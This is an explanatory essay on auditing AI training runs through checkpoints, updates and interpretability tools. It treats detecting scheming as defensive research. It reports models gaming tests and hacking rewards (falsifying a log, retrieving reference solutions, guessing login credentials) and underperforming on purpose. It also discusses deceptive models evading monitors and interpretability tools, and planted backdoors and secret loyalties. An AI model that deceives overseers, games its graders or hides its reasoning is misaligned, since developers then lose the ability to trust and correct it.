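# Auditing AI training runs by interpreting checkpoints, their differences and single gradient updates

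## What can be read while a model is being trained

Auditing a training run means finding out how an AI model got its properties by examining material from training as well as the final model. It is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Interpretability researchers have mostly studied finished models, but developers also save copies of a model during training (checkpoints), and in principle they can record every small adjustment made between one copy and the next. An auditor can therefore study a checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints, or a single adjustment.

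### From gradient to update

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

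The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of training methods, writes the same rule as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t g_t$$

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient at step t. If a weight stands at 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight moves to 0.480. Then the computer draws fresh text, computes a new gradient at the new weights, and takes another step. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each gradient comes from a random batch of text and not from the whole dataset. The batches are large. Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023 for research on training, took in 2,097,152 tokens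 at every step, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). One adjustment in such a run already averages over some two million tokens.

Hardly anyone trains a large language model with plain SGD. The rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights is the optimizer, and the change it actually makes is the update. In SGD the update is just the gradient, scaled and with its sign flipped. In Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, the relation is looser. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

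$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

and the update is

$$-\eta \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With the default β₁ of 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average m, while gradients ten or more steps old still make up about a third. A weight can therefore move even when the current batch produces no gradient for it. Because the update is divided by the square root of v, multiplying every gradient in the run by a hundred leaves the updates practically the same. Kingma and Ba point out that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most, whatever the gradient's size.

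AdamW, the variant that most developers use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the text in the batch. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, cite results in which another optimizer, Muon, beats AdamW in large-scale pretraining. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses Muon for most parts of its V4 models and AdamW for the rest (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Muon treats the update to a block of weights as a matrix, which can be split into independent patterns of different strengths. It brings all those strengths close to 1, so a pattern that was faint in the gradient becomes about as strong in the update as one that dominated the gradient.

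A gradient shows an auditor which way one batch of data pushed the model, while an update shows how the model actually changed. To work out one from the other, the auditor needs both the weights and the optimizer's running averages at that step.

### One process at three scales

Write u for the update at each step. The weights after T steps are the starting weights plus all the updates so far, so for any two checkpoints a and b

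$$\theta_b - \theta_a = \sum_{t=a}^{b-1} u_t$$

This is simple arithmetic and holds for every optimizer, provided that u includes every change to the weights, including AdamW's weight decay. *The Reference Matters* (2026) derives the version for plain gradient descent, where the difference equals minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients. Each gradient in that sum is computed at the weights the model had at that step. An auditor who computed gradients on all the later data using the first checkpoint would get a different sum, because the weights had already changed by the time the model was trained on most of that data.

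If a developer keeps 100 evenly spaced checkpoints from a run of 100,000 steps, the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints shows only the combined effect of 1,000 updates. These figures are realistic. Pythia's public checkpoints, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes, are close together at the very start of training and then 1,000 steps apart up to step 143,000. At Pythia's batch size, each 1,000-step interval covers about 2.1 billion tokens. Other developers publish far fewer checkpoints. Those of SmolLM3, another open model, are 40,000 steps apart.

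The difference between two checkpoints is the sum of the updates between them, so it also misses any changes that cancelled out. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measures this in OpenCoder, a model trained on program code at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. A thousand steps in one direction could move a weight about 0.3. If each step went up or down at random, the typical distance would be about 0.0095. The weights moved only 0.51 to 0.67 times the random-walk distance, and only 0.30 times over longer stretches late in training, because successive steps partly undid each other. The measurement covers one layer of one model, but it suggests that the difference between checkpoints can be small even when the weights moved a lot between them.

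### The stages of a run

A language model is trained in several stages, which use the same update rule but different data and losses. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it does the same on a much smaller set of example conversations and worked answers, which teaches it to respond like an assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the updates make the rewarded ones more likely. Many developers add preference training between SFT and RL, using pairs of a better and a worse answer. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

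The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published unusually full details of one such run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more selective text, and a third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. The remaining stages were SFT, DPO, and RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the 32-billion-weight model, the first three stages took about 47 days and the rest took about nine.

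Two details in that account complicate the simple sum of updates. The developers ran midtraining for the 32-billion-weight model twice in parallel and then merged models by combining their weights into one set, so the resulting checkpoint doesn't lie at the end of any single chain of updates. They also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, which produced other versions of the released model that they didn't develop further.

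The short final stages of training matter more than their length suggests. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released checkpoints from four families of open models, including Olmo 3. Post-training (everything from SFT onwards) moved the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size but changed behaviour sharply, while pretraining moved them by a third and behaviour drifted slowly. An auditor who ranked parts of a run by how far the weights moved would therefore wrongly start with pretraining.

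### Reading what is inside

Weights are hard to read directly, so most interpretability tools work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Activations differ with every input, even though the weights stay fixed between updates. In the usual architecture, described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each token has a long list of numbers called its residual stream. This list passes through the layers in order, and each layer adds something to it.

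A list of numbers is also a point in a space with many dimensions. Directions in this space often correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a tone or a topic, and much of the field relies on this observation. Such a direction is called a feature. This definition is informal, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfactory formal one.

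Researchers use a probe to test for a feature they have already thought of. They collect the model's activations on texts with and without some property, such as true and false statements, and fit a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations carry information about the property. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probes pick up correlations.

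A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of suspects. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, training the SAE means minimizing

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

where x̂ is the rewritten activation and a lists how strongly each entry is on. The first term penalizes a bad copy, the second penalizes the use of many entries at once. Dictionaries typically hold 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. That is because models seem to pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

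A sparse autoencoder (SAE) never reproduces a model's activations perfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with a dictionary of 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The entries an SAE learns also depend on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat text had one. This is a problem when auditing a training run, because refusal is the kind of behavior that appears between one stage and the next. Each SAE is also specific to the frozen model it was trained on, so comparing two checkpoints requires an additional tool, such as a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both.

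Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's output by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as one of the most direct ways to distinguish a feature that influences behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, that is some evidence that the label is correct.

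None of this describes the weights. Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionaries break up the inputs and outputs of a model's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. This objection is more serious for a model in training than for a finished one, because each update is a change to the weights.

### Hubinger's eight levels

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes inspection, which means examining the trained model, from training process transparency, which means understanding what happens during training, including when and why particular features emerge.

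He also separates best-case questions, where the researcher picks a piece of the model and asks what it does, from worst-case questions, where the researcher asks whether something of a given kind exists anywhere in the model. Answering best-case questions, however many, doesn't answer a worst-case one, since the thing in question may be in a part nobody has looked at. The same applies to a training run, where a perfect account of one update in the example above would leave 99,999 others unexplained.

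Two further distinctions complete the scheme. Some tools would stay accurate even if developers trained the model directly against their readings, and others would not. And some models might be deceptive in a specific sense, behaving well because they understand the training process and are playing along with it. Hubinger arranges the combinations into eight levels, roughly from easier to harder:

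1. Best-case inspection: understand most of the important parts of a trained model.
2. Best-case training process transparency: understand most of the important update steps and intermediate models.
3. Best-case transparency that is robust to training: train a model to show some property to the tools, and get a model that really has it.
4. Worst-case inspection of non-deceptive models: determine reliably whether a given structure exists anywhere in the model.
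5. Worst-case training process transparency for non-deceptive models: explain what in the training produced such a structure.
6. Worst-case robustness to training for non-deceptive models: reliably train a model to have or to lack such a structure.
7. Worst-case training process transparency for deceptive models: detect deception as it develops, even while the model tries to evade the tools.
8. Worst-case robustness to training for deceptive models: train the deception away.

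Hubinger expects researchers to solve parts of several levels at once rather than complete the levels one after another. He still thinks some levels depend on others. Level 2 needs level 1, because nobody can follow how a model changes without being able to read it at some point in training.

Level 2 most directly describes an audit of a training run. It requires describing how the model developed and explaining which properties of the data or the loss made it develop that way. Hubinger's main example of progress is the discovery that language models change suddenly early in training, when they form induction heads. These are components that complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B the next time A appears.

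An auditor with 100,000 updates has to decide which ones are important before reading any closely, and this is difficult. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed looking for abrupt changes, like the one that produces induction heads, and understanding a network one such transition at a time. They acknowledged two ways this could fail. Most structure might build up gradually, without abrupt changes, or transitions might happen almost constantly in some part of the weights, with no good way to choose among them.

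## What the training run may show that the finished model hides

Developers usually test a model for safety when training is over or nearly over, and for most properties that is early enough. If a checkpoint halfway through the run used slurs and the released model never does, the earlier behavior no longer matters. Auditing the run is useful for properties that are hard to check in the finished model but were easier to check earlier in training. Scheming may be such a property. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

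A schemer that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

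### Apollo Research's argument

In 2026, a researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, set out the case for auditing the training run. The argument starts from two qualities a schemer would need to pass every test of the finished model. First, it would have to be competently covert, judging well when it could get away with misbehaving and doing nothing flagrant while its developers had effective oversight. Second, its reasoning would have to be so opaque that nobody could form a good idea of how it would have acted in other circumstances. This opacity could be an accident of training rather than the model's doing. A schemer that lacks either quality gives itself away through its actions or its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers.

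The rest of the argument concerns how a model would come to have both qualities:

1. A schemer escapes detection only if it is both competently covert and opaque.
2. If a model becomes a schemer in training, it probably lacks one of these qualities at first.
3. Further training tends to supply the missing one.
4. So an intermediate checkpoint may show scheming that the final checkpoint doesn't.

Step 1 is close to a definition. The main uncertainty is in steps 2 and 3, the claims that scheming would be detectable at some point after pretraining and that it would be much harder to detect at the end. The author is very uncertain about these claims and puts a little over 50% on both being true. That estimate assumes scheming arises, and doesn't cover how likely that is.

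A model could bypass step 2 by never scheming in training and reasoning its way to scheming only after release. The author doubts that this could produce a consistent schemer that is hard to catch. Such a model would already need a stable goal of its own and an accurate idea of how closely people were watching it, and general reasoning is unlikely to provide either.

### Three routes to a schemer

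How visible the early stages of scheming would be depends on where the scheming comes from. The Apollo author uses Hubinger's division of the possible routes. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) also gives the odds he put on each route in early 2024.

Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Hubinger gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem and has since lowered it to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text have kept behaving like predictors, with no goals of their own, even at much larger scale. The Apollo author also thinks it unlikely. But if it did happen, examining the training run would help little, because the model would have to do all its scheming inside the computation of a single token, with no written reasoning to read. The author sees no reason to expect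 detection without major progress in interpretability.

The next route runs through personas. Pretraining on human writing leaves a model able to play many characters, and later training selects among them. It could select a bad one (10–15%). Scheming need not earn any reward here, so the model might never write it down. The Apollo author still expects signs, because training would first select a crude, generally bad character that misbehaves in many situations. Developers would then penalise each fault they saw, leaving a narrower character that misbehaves in only a few. Hubinger's examples fit the early part of this account. The misaligned personas that researchers have found so far put their bad reasoning in the chain of thought, and made-up scenarios are enough to elicit them.

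Hubinger doesn't expect that to last, and his reason counts against step 2. A weak model is best at playing AIs from fiction, which are easy to spot. A more capable model may do better by playing its own guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character is misaligned, it might hide from the start. The Apollo author's best answer is that no character drawn from pretraining text comes with knowledge of the particular oversight it will face, so it would have to misjudge that oversight a few times first.

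Both authors worry most about reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, to which Hubinger gave 20–25%. Such tasks reward planning, as well as gathering resources and influence. A model that has picked up a goal of its own, and would lose reward by acting on it, may try playing along. If that works, training rewards it for doing so. Hubinger adds that reward then stops correcting the goal, because the model's behaviour already looks right. Step 2 is strongest here because playing along is hard at first, so the model should need to spell it out in its chain of thought.

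The evidence should then become rarer, because each time training catches a model misbehaving, it also teaches the model what oversight can detect. The Apollo author expects written evidence to decline too, though with less confidence. Penalties for long answers discourage a model from writing out reasoning it can now do without writing, and training it to sound harmless can also change how it words its reasoning. Developers who find objectionable reasoning may also train on more acceptable examples until it disappears. The author sees a possible sign of the first effect in Apollo's own tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 mentions being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because it now recognizes tests so easily that it doesn't need to write this down. However, this compares two models rather than two points in one training run.

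### Reasoning about graders

Nobody has yet watched a schemer form in a real training run. The nearest evidence comes from the Apollo author, who points out that models reason more about their graders, the programs or models that score their answers, as reinforcement learning goes on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements showing this increase, but their results differ on how much of it people could read in the chain of thought.

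*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo, so this is not independent support. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training contained no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming overall rose on both kinds of test.

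Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, which grew steadily in one test while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did matter. In another test, signs that the model was thinking about evaluation increased over training when it learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not in a version where a low score would block it. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" also came to refer to graders and monitors, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. Someone with only the last checkpoint would see these words without the history that explains them.

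Comparing the end of this stretch with the released o3 comes closest to testing step 4, and the results are mixed. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. An auditor with only the released model would have missed nearly all of it. But OpenAI can't yet tell whether the later training removed the reasoning or taught the model not to write it down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform, an auditor would have seen more in the released model, where metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

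*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* raises the same doubt with a smaller experiment. As reinforcement learning progressed, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. The released o3 did this less than the two earlier checkpoints, and a reader discussing the experiment suggested that safety training had undone the tendency or at least masked it.

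Anthropic's measurements are harder to reconcile with the Apollo argument, even though the argument's author cites them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a search for grader awareness in coding tasks used for training. Researchers mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations at one token into a description in words. They ran it on 50 random tokens from each transcript, and another model judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The researchers distinguished passive awareness that a grader exists from reasoning about how to exploit the grader.

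Both kinds increased from checkpoint to checkpoint, mainly in tasks that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also flagged more cases at successive checkpoints, but far fewer overall. Almost all of the awareness was unwritten. These results support the claim that such reasoning grows during training, but count against the claim that it is legible early on. They also strengthen the case for looking inside checkpoints, since an auditor who only read what the model wrote would have missed most of the growth.

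These results need some caution because Anthropic analysed a different version of the model from the one it released, and the output of natural language autoencoders is sometimes made up. Probes built from contrasting pairs of prompts gave broadly similar results, while an attempt with sparse autoencoders failed. The model's awareness of graders seems fairly harmless. When the researchers steered against it, the model did less of what graders apparently like, such as announcing that it had followed the instructions, and its reward fell, but they saw no marked increase in misaligned behaviour. A schemer would need to think about its grader, but this kind of thinking is also common without any scheming.

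Legible reasoning also depends on developers not grading the chain of thought during training, but they sometimes grade it by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, discusses a case where this happened in some of OpenAI's training, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the damage. Still, an auditor would want to know about any such accident before trusting a chain of thought that shows no problems.

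### Catching deception before it starts

Hubinger made a related argument in 2022 that doesn't rely on written reasoning. Level 7 of his scheme in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* requires tools that work on a model that is trying to evade them. He thinks such a model would have simple defences. For example, it could resolve to act aligned until something very strange happens, and then reconsider. It wouldn't need to know its own weights or how the tools work, and until then there may be little for a tool to find.

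Hubinger suspects that explaining how a deceptive model developed is as hard as inspecting the finished model, even though explaining its development is in theory the bigger task. He thinks the only real chance of understanding a deceptive model is to understand its training. Before the model can evade an auditor's tools, it has to work out how to do so, and an auditor who followed training closely enough would see that planning as it formed.

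A reader of Hubinger's post objected that even if following the training would expose a deceptive model, there could be other ways to solve the inspection problem. The objection is right. Hubinger gives no reason why better tools could not find deception in the final weights, and the Apollo author accepts that if interpretability tools could do this, there would be no need to audit the run for scheming. This matters less for a practical audit than it seems, since a method can be worth using even if others would also work.

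Hubinger also proposes precursor checking, which looks for something that deception requires instead of deception itself. His example is planning far ahead. A model that optimizes only for its next few steps has little reason to give up reward now to protect a goal later, and how far ahead a model plans may be easier to check than whether it is lying. The method fails if the chosen precursor isn't necessary for deception. Hubinger's example has this weakness, because a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with its future versions and so act like one with long-range plans.

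Precursor checking suits a training run because the model starts with random weights and isn't deceptive at that point. If an auditor could confirm from then on that the precursor never appeared, the tools would only have to work on models that weren't deceptive. Hubinger treats precursor checking as a use for level 6 tools, which remain accurate even when developers train against their readings, and nobody has such tools. The checks would also have to be frequent enough that the precursor and the deception couldn't both appear between two consecutive checks.

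Some traits might still never be visible during training. Scheming that begins in pretraining might be like this, as might a capable persona that conceals itself from the beginning. If so, auditing the training run would be no better than testing the finished model.

### Faults that somebody put there

A developer or an intruder could also plant a fault on purpose, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger. Cryptographers have proved, under common assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model can find. Testing the finished model therefore can't guarantee in general that it has no backdoor. The training run may not reveal the backdoor either, because whoever plants it controls the run and can hide the tampering in something auditors take on trust, such as the random numbers used to set the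 starting weights.

Cruder planted behaviours should be easier to find. The Apollo author gives the example of a model with a secret loyalty, which favours one person or company while treating everyone else normally. Testers of the finished model would have to guess the trigger or detect a slight bias spread over thousands of answers. But somebody had to teach the model this loyalty, most likely through examples in the training data. The same goes for a developer who trains a model to underperform on certain tasks unless it sees a password.

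### Broken rewards and unexplained habits

The training run can be useful even to auditors who don't believe that models scheme. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers read an advanced model's chain of thought as it trained. They found ways the model was cheating, and bugs in its tasks that they could fix while training continued.

Anthropic now reviews training transcripts routinely. For Mythos 5, it had other Claude models summarise several hundred thousand of them. Anthropic found the model retrieving reference solutions from leftover files and choosing answers by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In a card puzzle near the end of training, the model's reasoning often started in plain language and turned into private jargon and symbols. Anthropic found no clear sign of unexpected, coherent goals. Its system card for the later Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a more serious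 problem. Some computer-use tasks had been rewarding the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to tasks outside the training set. Anthropic audited every task of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Testers of the finished model might well have noticed the guessing, but they would have had a harder time tracing it to the tasks that had rewarded it.

The cause of a bad habit determines how developers can fix it. They can repair or drop a single broken dataset, but if the habit comes from slight pressure across hundreds of tasks, there is no single thing to remove. The Apollo author reports that developers' staff tend to believe in local causes, and worries that they have an incentive to do so. One attempted repair shows why that worry is reasonable. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Anthropic removed parts of its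 training process that had accidentally encouraged models to reason about being tested. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, though less often than Haiku 4.5. Either those parts explained only some of the habit, or something else had pushed it back up.

### Four possible cases

What an audit of the run adds depends on whether a fault was visible during training and whether it is visible at the end.

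| | Visible in the finished model | Hidden in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible during training** | An earlier warning, a date for when the fault appeared, and a better chance of finding its cause | Possibly the only evidence that the fault exists |
| **Not visible during training** | A way to go back through saved checkpoints, now knowing what to look for | Nothing |

The Apollo argument concerns the top right cell, where evidence is difficult to interpret. An auditor who sees a fault at an earlier checkpoint but not at the last knows that the model once had it. Later training may have removed the fault or only hidden it, as in o3's log test.

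An audit can do harm in the bottom right cell. It would find nothing, just as it would for a model with no fault, and a developer could take the clean result as a reason to release the faulty model.

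## What to record, and who gets to see it

Auditing a training run depends on what the developer saved during the run. Repeating the run doesn't recover an unsaved checkpoint. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-weight model twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Across thousands of test prompts, the original and the two reruns behaved barely more alike than models trained from different random seeds.

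### The records that different audits need

| Record | What an auditor can do with it | What stays unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, saved at intervals | Test earlier versions of the model, look inside them and compare them | What the model was like at that point |
| Optimizer state, such as Adam's running averages | Restart training from a checkpoint and get the real updates | How a given step changed the model, as opposed to how the data pushed it |
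| Training data, in the order of use | Look up the text behind a change and recompute gradients | Which examples came between two checkpoints |
| Random seeds, code, settings and hardware | Rebuild the starting weights and any random choices made along the way | Whether a repeated step matches the original |
| Rollouts and rewards from reinforcement learning | Read what the model did during training and what earned reward | Whether training ever rewarded the model for playing along |
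| Per-example gradients | See which example in a batch pushed which weights | Nothing, if the other records are complete |
| A log of the developer's interventions | Match changes in the model to decisions people made | Whether a fault faded by itself or somebody trained it away |

A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task during reinforcement learning, including its written reasoning.

Some of these records are easy to get wrong. A random seed alone doesn't determine the order of the data, because in ordinary training software the order also depends on how many GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) share the work. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoided this by defining one fixed sequence of examples before dividing it among machines. They designed the pretraining of their 1.6-billion-weight model, Open-1B, so that anyone could check any step. They still had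 to record exceptions, because their software skipped ten updates after two batches produced unusually large gradients. An auditor with only the data order would wrongly assume that those steps changed the weights.

Developers should save rollouts as they happen, because they often can't generate the same ones again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that the software that writes rollouts and the software that trains on them compute quite different probabilities for the same tokens, partly because the two split each calculation across different numbers of GPUs. A trillion tokens of rollouts take up only 4 terabytes at four bytes per token. Developers should also keep each version of the grader, so that an auditor can see why an answer scored well.

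Per-example gradients are the only thing a developer can safely leave out of the record, because an auditor with the weights and the data can recompute them. Leaving them out saves a lot of storage.

### The storage arithmetic

A developer can record every weight change if the model is tiny. In *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023), researchers did this for a language model with 12.2 million weights. They split each change by training example, because they couldn't link a whole batch's change to the text behind it. The record filled 882 GB.

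Even that wasn't a full record. It left out the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back again, and by the experiment's own figures those tables hold about 11 million of the 12.2 million weights. The model went through 2,928 batches of 20 examples five times, which makes 292,800 examples. Working backwards from 882 GB at four bytes per number gives about 0.75 million recorded weights:

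0.75 million weights × 292,800 examples × 4 bytes ≈ 880 GB

Including the tables would have taken about 14 terabytes.

The researchers also estimated the cost for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They assumed 700 billion training tokens in examples of 1,000 tokens each and arrived at 490 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). OpenAI's published figures for GPT-3 are 300 billion tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens, or about 146.5 million examples:

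175 billion weights × 146.5 million examples × 4 bytes ≈ 103 exabytes

The researchers called even their higher figure a small burden and noted that compression would reduce it. This seems too optimistic, because at $10 per terabyte the disks for 103 exabytes would cost about a billion dollars, and the developer would also have to move all that data off the GPUs during training.

Other records are far smaller. Saving one change per step instead of one per example divides the total by the number of examples in a batch, which is 1,024 for batches the size of Pythia's. A checkpoint of 175 billion two-byte weights takes 350 GB. Adding the optimizer state makes it five times as large if the developer stores Adam's two averages at four bytes each, as Donaghy and colleagues did.

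| What the developer keeps from a GPT-3-sized run | Storage |
|---|---|
| Every weight change for every example | 103 exabytes |
| Every weight change for every step | 100 petabytes (0.1 exabytes) |
| 1,000 checkpoints with optimizer state | 1.75 petabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 350 terabytes |
| All the training text as tokens, in order | 1.2 terabytes |

### Replaying short stretches

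Given the figures in the table, a developer could compromise by saving checkpoints with their optimizer state, along with the data order. To see a particular update, an auditor would restart training from the last checkpoint before it. At Pythia's batch size, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take about 143,000 steps, so 1,000 checkpoints would be about 143 steps apart, and reaching any update would take at most a thousandth of the original computation. The auditor could then compute the gradient of any example in the batch, and so recover any part of the 103 exabytes on demand.

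However, a replay may not give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after almost every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs combine the pieces in different orders.

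How serious this problem is depends on the setting. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people exaggerate the problem and that careful engineering can largely solve it. The paper also cites more limited guidance from PyTorch, the standard training software. According to that guidance, training with fixed seeds and the right settings can repeat exactly on one platform and software version, but generally not across GPU types or software versions. An outside auditor is unlikely to have the developer's exact machines, and a developer returning to an old run may no longer have them either.

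Open-1B shows that exact replay across different hardware is possible. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own versions of the basic operations that add numbers in the same order on every device, so Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors all give identical results. Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same 48 GPUs. Because of this slowdown, they trained on a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and Open-1B scores worse than that model on most benchmarks.

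Few developers of leading models would accept a fivefold slowdown, and most interpretability work doesn't require one. An auditor who wants to know what one batch taught the model can tolerate rounding differences over 143 steps. Eliminating those differences matters more when the auditor doesn't trust the developer.

### How far apart to save checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints limit how many steps an auditor has to replay, but they record too little of the beginning of training, when a model changes fastest. Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on covers the beginning well and takes only 17 checkpoints for a run of 100,000 steps, but the last is at step 65,536, which leaves the final third of the run unrecorded. Pythia combines the two schemes, with doubling up to step 512 and even spacing after that. It would make sense to restart the doubling at each later stage of training, since post-training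 can change behaviour sharply with very small changes to the weights.

A developer can also save a checkpoint in response to events such as a jump in the gradient, a sudden change in a test score or a switch to new data. By then the change has already begun, so the most useful checkpoint is one from shortly before. A rolling store would solve this by keeping recent checkpoints for a while, then deleting them if nothing happens or making them permanent if something does. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme to verify training. The trainer holds the checkpoints from one pass through the data, keeps the few that a verifier selects and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The models tested had at most 500,000 weights and went through the data many times. Large language models often train on most of their pretraining data only once, so the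 trainer would have to hold checkpoints from a fixed number of steps instead.

Event-triggered saving only works for quantities that somebody is monitoring. A trait that grows slowly, or that nobody thought to measure, doesn't trigger a save, so a developer also needs to save checkpoints at regular intervals.

### Which models have public checkpoints

Researchers outside the large companies mostly depend on a few open families. Donaghy and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo, Apertus and Marin as released with their data and training recipes, while the developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM generally release only the final weights. The public gets no weights for closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

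Pythia remains useful despite its age because its developers published the exact data order along with closely spaced checkpoints. Open-1B has a fuller record, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, the dataset and the code. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. DataDecide, the collection that Chang and colleagues used, has three one-billion-weight runs with different seeds for each of 25 datasets, so a researcher can check whether a finding about one run also holds for the other two runs on the same dataset.

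Public records cover post-training less well. Open-1B's record stops at the end of pretraining. The Allen Institute released Olmo 3 models from the end of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and SmolLM3's developers also published checkpoints from its post-training steps. These are the best public material for studying the stages where the Apollo author expects scheming to arise, but the models are much weaker than those that worry people.

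### How an outsider could know the records are genuine

A developer could give an auditor a false record, for example by leaving out a dataset or joining the early checkpoints of a clean run to the later checkpoints of another. Repeating the whole run to check the record would take as much compute as training the model, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, so researchers have looked for tests that need less.

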